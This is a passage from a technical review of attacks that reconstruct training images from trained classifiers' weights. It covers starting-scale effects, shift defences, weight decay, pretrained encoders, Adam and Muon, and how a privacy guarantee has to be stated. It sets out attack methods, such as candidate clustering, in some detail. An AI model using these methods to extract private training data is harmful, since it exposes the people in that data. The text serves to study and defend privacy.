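Refael and colleagues used artificial data to test how much the starting scale matters. They drew 500 random points, 250 per class, from the unit sphere in 784 dimensions and labelled each by the sign of its first coordinate. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 neurons for 500,000 passes, to a loss of $10^{-7}$. They then attacked it without a penalty, starting the candidates on spheres of various radii. A larger radius represented an attacker who knew less about the data.

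All the runs ended with an objective between 330 and 332, but the distance from the five best reconstructions to the training set grew as the starting radius moved away from the true one. An attacker who compared only the final objectives would have had little reason to prefer the run with the right radius.

This is good evidence that the starting point affects the outcome, but weaker evidence that the searches found the alternative solutions in the theorems, because those have an objective of zero and these runs stopped at 330. The network's starting weights may account for most of that 330. Refael and colleagues don't report the size of those weights, but the default in PyTorch, a common software library, would give a network of this shape starting weights with a squared length of about 334. The candidates may therefore have accounted for roughly what training added to the weights.

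Refael and colleagues also don't report the objective at the true points with the best multipliers. If it is about 330 as well, the attacker really can't use the equations to tell which result is right. A much lower value would mean that all the searches had failed, and that a better search might succeed without any prior.

The distances would also follow this trend if the search hardly moved its candidates. A random point at radius 1 is about 1.4 away from a given training point, and one at radius 10 is about 10 away. Moving the candidates inwards would remove much of that error, and 284 of the 784 dimensions contain no training data. An attacker who knew nothing about the radius could start near zero.

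### Starting from the wrong photographs

Runkel and colleagues also studied the starting point with a different attack, which searches for images that would reproduce the known weights if a network were trained on them. An inner loop trains a network on the current candidate images, and an outer loop adjusts the candidates to bring the resulting weights closer to the known weights. They tried three kinds of starting point on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, an affine one (a linear classifier with a bias) and a network with one hidden layer of 6,144 neurons.

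| Starting images | Squared distance to the real weights, affine | Squared distance to the real weights, one hidden layer | Images at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| The training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | The training images, or close to them |
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The starting photographs |

For the network with a hidden layer, the run that ended in noise matched the real weights about 28 times more closely than the run that started from the real training data. An attacker who ranked results by how closely they matched the weights would therefore have chosen the run that ended in noise.

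Runkel and colleagues explain why such an attack can fail. If the network fits a set of inputs perfectly, the training loss on them has zero gradient, so those inputs explain the weights as well as the real ones do. Even one correctly classified image, repeated many times, would be enough. The argument doesn't apply to the attack of Haim and colleagues, whose candidates must together reproduce the whole weight vector, not merely leave it unchanged. These results therefore provide little evidence about the stationarity equations.

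The runs with Buzaglo and colleagues' attack are more relevant, because it does use those equations. It too mostly returned the photographs it started from. Runkel and colleagues also started both attacks from blends of training images and other photographs. When the training images made up less than half of the blend, the results were on average closer to the other photographs. The same would happen if the search never moved its candidates, so the equations can't have been pulling them strongly towards the training set.

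An attacker who started the search from similar photographs did worse than one who started from faint noise, despite knowing far more about the data. It is therefore odd to describe this as a lack of prior knowledge. Such knowledge may be more useful after the search, for judging which results look real.

Even then the attacker can be wrong. Among the first 40 reconstructions from the tuned noise, Runkel and colleagues found some that looked like plausible training images but did not resemble their nearest match in the training set. They conclude that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. For networks trained with differential privacy, *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves an upper limit on the probability that a possible data point was in the training set, even when an attack outputs an image close to it. Runkel and colleagues have no such limit, so a better way to filter out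 false reconstructions could remove the protection they observed. An attacker could partly filter them by checking the size of the network's output, which is the same for every training image on the margin. This check would not catch the distant solutions in the fourth theorem, because they are also on the margin.

### Shifting the data by a secret amount

If the attack depends on knowing where the data lie, developers could defend against it by shifting the data. Refael and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture as Haim and colleagues. They added 0.5 to every pixel in one test and 5 in another, then ran the attack without a penalty. With the smaller shift, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With the larger shift, the attack failed entirely.

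Refael and colleagues edited the trained network of Haim and colleagues instead of training new networks on the shifted images. They replaced each first-layer bias $b_j$ with $b_j - w_j \cdot u$, where $u$ is the shift, so the edited network gives the same outputs on shifted images as the original gave on unshifted ones. They say that training on shifted data, from correspondingly shifted starting weights, would lead to the same network. This is wrong, because the gradient for a neuron's input weights contains the input, so shifting the inputs changes how those weights move during training.

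The one-neuron network had $v = 0.669$, $w = 0.598$ and $b = 0.299$, and the attacker recovered the training input as $w/b = 2$. If the input is shifted by 5 to 7, a network trained to the limit on it would have $w/b = 7$, so the attacker would recover the shifted input exactly. Editing the original network's bias instead gives $b = -2.69$ and $w/b = -0.22$. No training set satisfies the stationarity equations for the edited network, because they require $v^2 = w^2 + b^2$, but $v^2$ is 0.45 and $w^2 + b^2$ is 7.6.

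The attack on the edited CIFAR-10 network may therefore have failed because the true images no longer satisfied the equations, not because the attacker lacked a prior. To test the proposed defence, someone would have to train on the shifted images.

A shift that is the same for every pixel would be hard to keep secret. Everyone knows the range of natural images, so an attacker who recovered a picture with all its pixels between 5 and 6 would see what the developers had done. The attacker could also search for the shift, since it is only one more number in an attack that already tries 100 combinations of settings. And whoever uses the classifier must apply the shift to each new image, so a device that does this would have to store it where an attacker could read it. A different secret shift for each pixel would be much harder to guess, but an attacker could still read it from the device.

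Smorodinsky and colleagues object that Refael and colleagues offer no provable defence and do not rule out that an attacker could extract the necessary prior knowledge. Two of the three critics, Smorodinsky and Safran, also worked on the paper they criticise. In that paper, Refael and colleagues concede that an attacker might infer the data's range from the model.

In the edited one-neuron network, the original bias must have satisfied $v^2 = w^2 + b^2$, so it was either 0.299 or −0.299, and the shift was either 5 or 4. With more neurons, each would give its own pair of possible shifts, and the true shift would have to appear in every pair. This method works only if the network is at an exact KKT point and the shift is a single number. If each of 3,072 pixels had its own shift, 1,000 neurons would give too few equations to find them all.

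### Whether longer training protects the data

The claim that better-converged networks are safer rests on Refael and colleagues' theorems about approximate KKT points. These theorems allow wrong solutions to lie further away as the error in the stationarity condition shrinks. Their experiments did not vary the length of training. Haim and colleagues reported instead that longer training helps the attack, although their runs showed little difference.

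Habani and colleagues also treat convergence as helpful to the attacker. They use the term "reachability" for how quickly a training algorithm approaches its limiting direction, and they attribute the weak reconstructions from networks trained by gradient descent partly to slow convergence. Refael and Lindenbaum co-wrote both this paper and the one that calls well-converged networks safer.

The evidence for reachability is indirect. Habani and colleagues say they retrained all their CIFAR-10 networks to a loss below $10^{-8}$. With 100 training images, the 30 best reconstructions from gradient descent had an average SSIM of 0.623 after retraining, but they give no score for the same network at an earlier stage. With 500 images, they report the same scores as in their main experiment for all three training algorithms, so these scores don't show what the extra training did.

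Both claims could be true of different attackers. Longer training brings the true images closer to satisfying the equations, which should help a search that starts in the right region. It also makes distant solutions fit, which could mislead a search that starts far from the true images. Haim and colleagues used a penalty and tuned the starting scale, so their finding does not contradict a claim about attackers without a prior. But if starting near zero is enough to avoid the distant solutions, longer training protects only against attackers who choose a bad start.

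An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would train one network, saving its weights each time the loss fell by another factor of 100. For each saved network, they would measure how closely the true images satisfy stationarity, relative to the norm of the weights, since the norm grows during training. They would then run the same attack, without a penalty, on every saved network, starting once from faint noise and once from noise that is far too large. If Refael and colleagues are right, the reconstructions from large noise should get worse as the true images come to fit the equations better. The reconstructions from faint noise should improve if convergence helps an attacker who starts well.

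The set of images on the margin can change during training, so the comparison should include only images that are on the margin in every saved network. It should also record the reconstructions throughout each search, because Shen and colleagues found that reconstructions can get worse while the loss is still falling. Other searches could start from the true images and from distant splits of them. If longer training made these searches drift away from the true images, or stay at splits from which they had returned after less training, that would be direct evidence of the protection that Refael and colleagues claim.

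## Other losses, architectures and optimizers

Haim and colleagues mostly attacked fully connected binary classifiers that they had trained by plain gradient descent from unusually small starting weights. Few developers train classifiers this way. Later researchers changed most of these conditions, and some of the changes made the attack easier.

### More than two classes

A classifier with $C$ classes has $C$ outputs, one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The maximum-margin problem now requires the correct class to beat every other class by at least 1. With $\Phi_j$ for the score of class $j$, stationarity becomes

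$$\theta = \sum_i \sum_{j \ne y_i} \lambda_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \big( \Phi_{y_i}(\theta; x_i) - \Phi_j(\theta; x_i) \big),$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is zero unless the lead over class $j$ is exactly 1. With ten classes, each candidate image therefore has nine multipliers. When Buzaglo and colleagues searched over all of them, the attack failed. They reasoned that an image on the margin usually has only one closest rival class, so they kept one multiplier per candidate and compared the correct class only with its strongest rival:

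$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \Phi_{y_i}(\theta; x_i) - \max_{j \ne y_i} \Phi_j(\theta; x_i) \Big)$$

This version worked. The longer form isn't hopeless, though, since Habani and colleagues later used it to recover recognisable images from some ten-class networks.

More classes made networks easier to attack. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered 101 of 500 CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM above 0.4 from a network with ten classes, compared with 40 from one with two. In another series with 500 images, they found more than six times as many good reconstructions with ten classes as with two, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The number of equations can't explain the effect, because the extra outputs raise the number of weights only from 4,074,000 to 4,083,000. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that more images end up on the margin when each one must be separated from nine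 other classes.

### Weight decay gives the same equation

Weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, seemed likely to protect the training data, because it stops the weights from growing without limit as the margin theorem requires. In fact it leads to the same kind of equation by a much shorter route. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one example and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then minimizes

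$$\sum_i \ell\big(\Phi(\theta; x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

At any point where the gradient of this total is zero,

$$\theta = \sum_i \mu_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \mu_i = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Phi}\big(\Phi(\theta; x_i), y_i\big).$$

The weights are again a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training examples. The derivation applies to every stationary point and doesn't require a homogeneous network, a particular loss, correct classification of the training set or infinitely long training.

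With the logistic loss, $\mu_i = y_i / \big(\beta(1 + e^{q_i})\big)$, where $q_i$ is again the label times the output. Every example now contributes, but those near the margin still dominate in practice, because an example whose $q$ is 5 higher than another's contributes only about 1/150 as much.

The one-neuron network shows how much weight decay helps an attacker. Without it, training from $v = w = 1$ and $b = 0$ reached a loss of one millionth, but the attacker still estimated the input as 3.4 instead of 2. With $\beta = 0.01$, training can settle at $v \approx 1.555$, $w \approx 1.391$ and $b \approx 0.695$. The attacker's estimate, $w/b$, is then exactly 2, even though the loss on the example is still about 0.0045.

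Weight decay also gradually removes the contribution of the starting weights. Each step at learning rate $\eta$ first multiplies the existing weights by $1 - \eta\beta$. After a million steps with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, about 1/22,000 of the starting weights is left.

However, the penalty strength $\beta$ matters. If training stops when the total gradient is $g$ instead of zero, the weights differ from the weighted sum by $g/\beta$, so a very weak penalty magnifies the remaining error. A very strong penalty prevents the network from fitting the data.

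Buzaglo and colleagues tested a range of weight decay strengths on networks with the usual starting weights, which resist the attack without weight decay. At some strengths, the attack produced significantly more good reconstructions from these networks than from the networks with small starting weights. Weight decay also placed more images on the margin and changed the test error little. The attack even worked on some networks that misclassified part of their training set.

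Because weight decay is common, this makes the attack considerably more relevant to ordinary training. (The papers disagree about how small the 2022 starting weights were. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, give a variance of about $d^{-1.5}$, which for CIFAR-10 means a standard deviation of 0.0024, or 24 times the $10^{-4}$ that Haim and colleagues state.)

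### Regression and convolutional networks

The derivation works for any differentiable loss, so Buzaglo and colleagues also attacked regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. They used the same CIFAR-10 images, with −1 and +1 as numerical targets, and three losses: the squared error, the error to the power 2.5, and the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. The attack recovered images with all three losses.

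The images with the highest loss were the easiest to recover. For the squared error, the formula gives $\mu_i = 2\,(y_i - \Phi(\theta; x_i))/\beta$, so an example's weight in the sum is proportional to the network's error on it, and an example fitted perfectly has zero weight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, concludes that leakage is concentrated on examples on the margin. Regression has no margin, and leakage is concentrated on the poorly fitted examples instead.

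Weight decay also made convolutional networks vulnerable, after the 2022 attack had failed on them. Buzaglo and colleagues trained one on 500 CIFAR-10 images with the usual starting weights and $\beta = 0.001$. Its first layer slides 32 filters of $3 \times 3$ pixels across the image, and two fully connected layers follow. A filter has only 27 weights, so it can't resemble a whole photograph the way a few neurons in the 2022 networks did. But the next layer has roughly 30 million weights, which leaves plenty of room for information about the images.

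Larger filters made recovery harder, and at some intermediate sizes the attack recovered nothing. Recovery improved again as the filters approached the full 32 by 32 pixels, where the first layer becomes fully connected. Buzaglo and colleagues do not know why recovery is hard at intermediate sizes. The equation holds at those sizes too, so a stationary point doesn't guarantee a successful search.

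### Larger training sets

The next table compares the logistic loss and the squared error by the number of good reconstructions from two-class CIFAR-10 networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons.

| Training images | Recovered, logistic loss | Recovered, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| 50 | 26 (52%) | 34 (68%) |
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 48 (48%) |
| 300 | 54 (18%) | 35 (12%) |
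| 500 | 49 (10%) | 17 (3%) |

(Buzaglo and colleagues write that even their larger models gave up at most 8% of 500 images, but their own counts include this 49, which is 9.8%.)

As the training set grows, the number of recovered images levels off at around 50 with the logistic loss and falls with the squared error, so the share recovered falls quickly in both cases. Making the network wider doesn't obviously solve this. The largest network that Buzaglo and colleagues attacked had 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer and about 132 million weights, and was trained on 5,000 images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. It had about 8.6 equations per unknown in the training set, three times as many as the main 2022 network, yet the attack recovered only a few dozen images.

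These counts may depend more on the search than on what the weights contain. Buzaglo and colleagues suspect that a better attack could recover many more of the 5,000 images.

### Classifiers on top of a pretrained encoder

Developers with few images usually take a large network that someone else has trained, called the encoder, and use it to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then train a small classifier on the embeddings. This form of transfer learning suits the attacker because the classifier and its training set are small and the encoder is often public.

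In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers trained on embeddings from four encoders, ViT, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP. Each embedding had 768 numbers, and each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. In the main experiments, each classifier was trained on 100 images, either photographs of dishes or photographs of animals and plants, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Seven of the eight two-class models classified more than 95% of new images correctly and the eighth 85%, far better than the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

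The attack has two stages. The first uses the same equation as before to search for embeddings instead of pixels. A training set of 100 embeddings and their multipliers has 76,900 unknowns, compared with about 385,000 weights. The same 100 images would have about 15 million pixel values, so the encoder makes the problem much smaller.

The second stage turns an embedding back into a picture. For three of the encoders, Oz and colleagues searched for an image whose embedding points in the same direction as the recovered one. To do this, they adjusted the weights of a second, untrained network that outputs the image. Adjusting these weights instead of the pixels favours natural-looking pictures. This method gave poor results for CLIP, so they used an existing image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input.

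The results are less exact than the best CIFAR-10 reconstructions. Many pictures clearly resemble a training image in content and layout but don't match it pixel for pixel. Some of the error comes from the second stage, since even the true embedding of a training image produces a somewhat different picture. The CLIP pictures are the weakest evidence, because the generator produces a convincing photograph from almost any embedding. When the recovered embedding was poor, the generator still produced a picture of the right class, such as a plate of tacos, but this doesn't show which images of that class were in the training set.

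The recovered embeddings also often had the wrong length, for reasons that Oz and colleagues do not fully understand. A ReLU network without biases would allow this error, as in the one-neuron example. The length doesn't matter for most encoders, because the second stage uses only the direction. But the CLIP generator needs the right length, which Oz and colleagues took from the true training embeddings. An outsider wouldn't have those embeddings.

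The attack didn't require unusually long training. For one DINO classifier, reconstructions began to appear after about 1,000 steps and levelled off at about 2,000, while test accuracy was still rising slowly at 10,000. Weight decay may explain this timing. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.08 or 0.16, the starting weights lost about two thirds of their size every 600 to 1,250 steps.

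### Choosing reconstructions without the training set

Fifty to a hundred runs of the first stage give 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings. Converting one into an image takes about half an hour on a graphics processor, so converting 25,000 would take 17 months. In their main experiments, Oz and colleagues converted only the 40 candidates closest to the true training embeddings, a selection only the developers could make.

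Oz and colleagues then tested a method that an outsider could use. Runs that start from different noise should produce similar candidates only where they have found a real training example, so good candidates should form clusters. They grouped 25,000 candidates from a DINO classifier into 1,000 clusters and kept the 45 largest, which held between 100 and 8,000 candidates each. They averaged the embeddings in each cluster and converted only the averages into pictures, many of which resembled training images.

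This is a real advance on the 2022 attack, which left an outsider with 100,000 images and no way to rank them. The method also worked on 50,000 candidates from a CIFAR-10 network trained on 500 images. For a wide range of cluster counts, the 150 largest clusters included many good reconstructions. With too many clusters, the large ones no longer corresponded to training images. An outsider would still have to decide which of the 45 pictures to believe, and Oz and colleagues do not report how often a large cluster matches no training image. Agreement between runs is good evidence that the search keeps finding the same solution, but many runs could also converge on a wrong one.

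### Where the attack stops

Oz and colleagues extended the first stage to training sets of up to 2,000 images, and they expect it to work on larger ones. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the same equations for membership inference, describes all these reconstruction attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to fully connected networks.

The experiments leave out several common practices. Buzaglo and colleagues did not attack networks with skip connections or networks trained with augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or recolours the images. Oz and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, so their results don't cover fine-tuning, where developers continue to train the encoder. Convolutional encoders were harder to invert than the four they used.

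The attack also does poorly when the classifier is a single linear layer on top of the encoder, which is what many developers use. The linear theory predicts this, since the attacker has only one weighted sum to work with. Oz and colleagues suggest linear classifiers, larger training sets and training without weight decay as simple defences, but warn that some of these may reduce accuracy and that a better attack might overcome them.

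### Adam and Muon maximize other margins

All the attacks so far assume gradient descent, but most large models are trained with other optimizers. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so every weight moves by roughly the same amount at each step. Muon takes the average recent gradient of a whole weight matrix and rescales it so that it stretches all directions equally.

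These rules change what "largest margin at a fixed length" means, because each optimizer has its own norm, or measure of length. For gradient descent, it is the Euclidean length. For Adam, it is the largest absolute value of any weight. For Muon, it is the largest spectral norm of any layer, where the spectral norm is the greatest length a matrix can give a vector of length 1.

A linear classifier with one training example, $(3, 1)$ with label +1, shows why the norm being minimized matters to an attacker. Its two weights must satisfy $3w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.3, 0.1)$, which has the same direction as the example. The solution that minimizes the larger absolute weight is $(0.25, 0.25)$. The examples $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$ would have given this second solution too, so an attacker who sees it learns only that both coordinates of the example are positive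 and, if the margin is known, that they add up to 4.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that idealized versions of both optimizers converge to the direction of a KKT point for their own norm. The network must be homogeneous and the loss logistic, exponential or similar. The proof also assumes that:

- the network's output has a continuous derivative in the weights, which includes squared ReLUs but not ordinary ones
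- the steps are infinitely small and the learning rate falls at a suitable rate
- the direction of the weights converges, with a positive margin
- Adam lacks the small constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero

Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient flow converges in direction, but for Adam and Muon this is still an assumption. For ordinary ReLU networks, the theorem also requires the network's gradients at the training examples to stabilize. They stabilize if each neuron eventually stays on or stays off for each example, but this appears not to have happened in Gronich and Vardi's own experiments with two-layer networks on 2,048 MNIST digits.

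The same experiments still support the prediction. Gradient descent reached the largest margin in the Euclidean norm, and Muon did so in the spectral norm. In the largest-weight norm, Adam came close behind Signum, a simpler optimizer that uses only the signs of the averaged gradient. The pattern held for both ordinary and squared ReLUs. Gronich and Vardi left open whether reconstruction would work on such networks.

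### An attack for each optimizer

Habani and colleagues built the corresponding attacks. Write $r = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ for the candidates' weighted sum. For gradient descent, stationarity requires $r$ to equal $\theta$. For another norm it requires $r$ to be aligned with $\theta$ in a sense that depends on the norm, and the attack minimizes

$$\sum_k \left( 1 - \frac{\langle r_k, W_k \rangle}{\lVert r_k \rVert_*\, \lVert W_k \rVert} \right)^2,$$

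where $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$, $r_k$ is the corresponding part of $r$, and $\langle r_k, W_k \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their entries. In the Euclidean case the fraction is the cosine of the angle between $r_k$ and $W_k$. For Muon, $\lVert r_k \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $r_k$. For Adam it is the sum of absolute values, and the attack uses one term for the whole network. The fraction is never above 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the two are aligned.

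Adam's version is easy to satisfy. It only requires the sum $r$ to be zero at every weight smaller than the largest and to have the right sign at the weights that tie for largest. In the linear example both weights tie, so every input with two positive numbers satisfies it.

Habani and colleagues measure this difference by weight-specificity. It is the number of independent, continuously varying quantities that someone could read off from the optimizer's requirement on $r$. They give three values:

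- Gradient descent has $p - 1$, where $p$ is the number of weights, because the requirement fixes the whole direction of $\theta$.
- Muon has $m + n - 2$ for each layer with an $m \times n$ matrix, if a single direction is stretched most. The requirement then fixes only that input direction and the output direction it maps to, which have $n - 1$ and $m - 1$ free numbers.
- Adam has 0. The requirement depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, and these don't vary continuously.

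For the main CIFAR-10 architecture, the specificity values are 4,073,999, 7,068 and 0. They differ from the numbers of equations, which are nearly the same across the optimizers for typical weights. The network's own gradients also carry information about the weights. Specificity therefore doesn't determine how much an attacker can recover. It ranks gradient descent far above Muon, but the main experiments found the reverse.

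The stronger argument about Adam concerns weights at a KKT point, which are not typical. Minimizing the size of the largest weight tends to push nearly all the weights up to the same size, as in the linear example, and a weight that ties for largest gives the attacker a sign instead of an equation. Habani and colleagues prove that, under a nondegeneracy condition, at most one equation per margin example remains. If all 500 CIFAR-10 images were on the margin, the attacker would have at most 500 equations for about 1.5 million unknowns. The condition also implies that all but 500 of the four million weights have exactly the same size. A network is unlikely to be in that state after 10,000 steps, and Habani and colleagues do not report checking for it.

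### What the attacks recovered

The main measure is the average SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions, after matching each candidate to at most one training image. All networks in the next table had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and were trained on 500 images. "All priors" means penalties on pixels outside the normal range, on differences between neighbouring pixels and on large pixel values.

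| Training set | Prior | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | None | 0.229 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | All priors | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | None | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | All priors | 0.434 | 0.260 | 0.580 |
| MNIST, two classes | None | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.431 |
| MNIST, two classes | All priors | 0.451 | 0.266 | 0.660 |

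Habani and colleagues tried six settings of the prior on each of the three tasks, and Muon came first in all 18 combinations. On MNIST, the priors helped most where the attack already worked, raising the score by 0.229 for Muon and 0.017 for Adam. On two-class CIFAR-10, they helped Adam most. Habani and colleagues attribute this to smoother candidates looking more like photographs in general, without getting closer to particular training images. If so, neither a score near 0.24 nor gradient descent's score of 0.229 is evidence of reconstruction.

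That low score makes the comparison with Muon hard to interpret. Buzaglo and colleagues obtained 40 reconstructions scoring above 0.4 from a network of the same design trained by gradient descent, so their best 30 would average more than 0.4. Their more lenient matching procedure may account for part of the difference. Habani and colleagues also used Muon only for the matrix between the two hidden layers and trained the first and last layers by gradient descent. About three quarters of the weights are in the first layer, where the attack uses the ordinary Euclidean condition. Gronich and Vardi's theorems don't cover this mixture of optimizers.

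Habani and colleagues varied the number of training images and found that gradient descent nearly closed the gap with 100 images. These runs used two-class CIFAR-10, the pixel-range prior and the networks they had retrained to a very low loss.

| Training images | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 0.585 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
| 500 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.613 |
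| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the best 30 are 60% of a training set of 50 but only 3% of one of 1,000. Within each row, Muon's lead ranges from 0.075 to 0.379. It shrank to between 0.006 and 0.029 in the three other architectures that Habani and colleagues tried with 500 images. They attribute much of the gap to the amount of training each optimizer needed, since the Muon networks took about 10,000 steps to reach a loss that gradient descent reached after a million. The experiments therefore don't show that networks trained with Muon leak more training data in general.

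### Whether Adam protects the training data

Adam's low scores are more consistent. Adam had the lowest average over the best 30 reconstructions in every experiment here, and less than half the score of the better of the other two in every size and architecture Habani and colleagues tried. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on Adam for privacy. They tested only small fully connected networks and one family of attacks, and they say they provide no formal privacy guarantee. Although they gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by choosing the attack's settings according to how well the results matched the training images, a different kind of attack might still do better. Their attack also assumes that the network has come close to the KKT point for Adam's norm. If it hasn't, the attack may fail even though the weights contain enough information to recover the images.

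Weight decay could remove the protection. The derivation for networks trained with weight decay does not depend on the optimizer. If Adam minimizes a loss that includes the penalty and converges to a point where the total gradient is zero, the weights are the same kind of weighted sum that gradient descent would produce, and the attack of Buzaglo and colleagues applies. Habani and colleagues do not report testing this case.

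AdamW, a widely used variant, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so this argument doesn't cover it. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof that, for smooth models, AdamW's limits satisfy the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss under a cap on the largest weight. At such a limit, weights below the cap have zero gradient and weights at the cap have a gradient of known sign. An attacker would therefore again learn the signs of gradients, whereas gradient descent with weight decay reveals their sizes.

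## What a guarantee has to state

Neither the attacks on image classifiers nor the apparent protection from Adam comes with a guarantee. A guarantee of either kind would be a theorem, and a theorem about reconstruction has to state five things:

- which networks and training sets it covers
- what the attacker knows besides the weights
- what counts as success, such as an exact copy of a training example, a copy within some distance, or a list of candidates of which some fraction is genuine
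- how probable success is, and over which random choices (the training data, the starting weights, noise added during training, or the attacker's own guesses)
- how long the attack may take

If any of these is weak enough, the theorem can be true and still have no bearing on privacy.

### True theorems that promise nothing

A guarantee has to state which networks it covers, and those networks have to exist. For example, the claim "every network with a logistic loss of exactly zero reveals its training set" is true only because no such network exists.

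An attack can also succeed entirely because of what the attacker knows. Suppose an attacker has 499 of the 500 training images, along with the average training image, which is stored in the deployed classifier. Multiplying the average by 500 and subtracting the 499 known images gives the missing one. This attack always succeeds, even if the weights are random numbers, because it doesn't use them.

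If success is defined too loosely, an attacker can succeed by guessing. Suppose the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and a guess within 0.01 counts as a match. Then the 50 numbers 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99 include a match for every possible input. With black-and-white images, an attacker can output any image together with its negative, and one of the two will agree with a given training image on at least half the pixels. *Data Reconstruction: When You See It and When You Don't* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which an attacker who makes two random guesses succeeds at least three times out of four.

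Overlong lists are also a problem in practice. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) criticises a method for reconstructing census records, and reports that it produced 4 to 48 times as many non-existent types of record as there were real types in the data. Even if the method found every real type, at most 20% of its list would be genuine at a ratio of 4, and 2% at a ratio of 48. A guarantee can exclude such lists by fixing the fraction that must be genuine, as Smorodinsky and colleagues do for one-dimensional inputs. It should also state how much of the training set the attacker recovers, since a list consisting of one training example is 100% genuine.

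A guarantee that gives a probability of success must also state what is random. Suppose developers draw 500 training images at random from a public collection of 1,000. An attacker who always outputs the same photograph from the collection, without looking at the network, succeeds with probability 1/2 over the draw. Once the training set is fixed, the same attack either always succeeds or always fails.

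Finally, an attacker with unlimited time could train a network on every possible training set and see which ones reproduce the weights. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-10 images, so this search is infeasible even if the attacker is missing only one training image.

### Comparing an attacker with itself

In most of these cases, the attacker would do as well without the network. A definition of reconstruction therefore needs a baseline for what an attacker could achieve without the network, and Cohen and colleagues show that this baseline is hard to choose.

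In their main example, each training image is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2 and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. One natural baseline is the success rate of the best fixed guess. That guess is the Mona Lisa, which is in practically every training set, so the baseline is close to 1. No attacker can noticeably beat it, so even an attack that recovered the citizens' photographs wouldn't count as a breach.

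Another option is to count an output as a reconstruction only if it would rarely match a fresh training set from the same source. This excludes the Mona Lisa, but it requires a cut-off for "rarely". Suppose the data are random bits and the attacker must name one position and its value. Every answer matches a fresh data set half the time, so with a cut-off below one half, no answer counts, and even an algorithm that published all its data would pass as safe.

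Cohen and colleagues propose to let the attacker serve as the baseline. The attacker sees a model trained on a data set $S$ and produces an output $z$. They then score $z$ against $S$ and against an independent data set $T$ from the same source. The training algorithm is "Narcissus-resilient" if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[z \text{ matches } S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[z \text{ matches } T] + \delta,$$

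where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The Mona Lisa matches both sets and so is no evidence of a breach. A citizen's photograph matches $S$ but almost never $T$. Scoring image reconstructions against photographs from outside the training set, the control that Haim and colleagues did not report, would apply the same idea.

This protection can fail when developers release more than one thing. Suppose each record consists of a secret string of bits and a random key of the same length. The key alone reveals nothing about the secret, and neither does the secret encrypted with the key, but anyone with both can recover the secret.

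The definition also requires a source of random training sets, whereas a real attacker faces one network trained on one set. Cohen and colleagues handle this case by comparing the lengths of computer programs. An example counts as extracted if a short program can produce it from the weights, but any program that produces it without the weights must be much longer. They judge the 2022 attack a high-quality extraction, assuming that describing close copies of 45 training images would take far more code than the attack itself. This assumption is plausible because the 45 originals contain about 138,000 bytes, although noisy copies need fewer. But the attack can meet their criterion if the 45 matches appear anywhere in its output, whether or not an outsider could find them among the 100,000 candidates.

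Nobody can fully check such a judgement either, because no general method finds the shortest program that produces a given output. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any single definition of reconstruction would work. They instead give two separate conditions, one that is sufficient for a system to be safe and one that is sufficient for an attack to be convincing.

### An attacker who knows every example but one

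*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the weights, the training procedure and every training example except one. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

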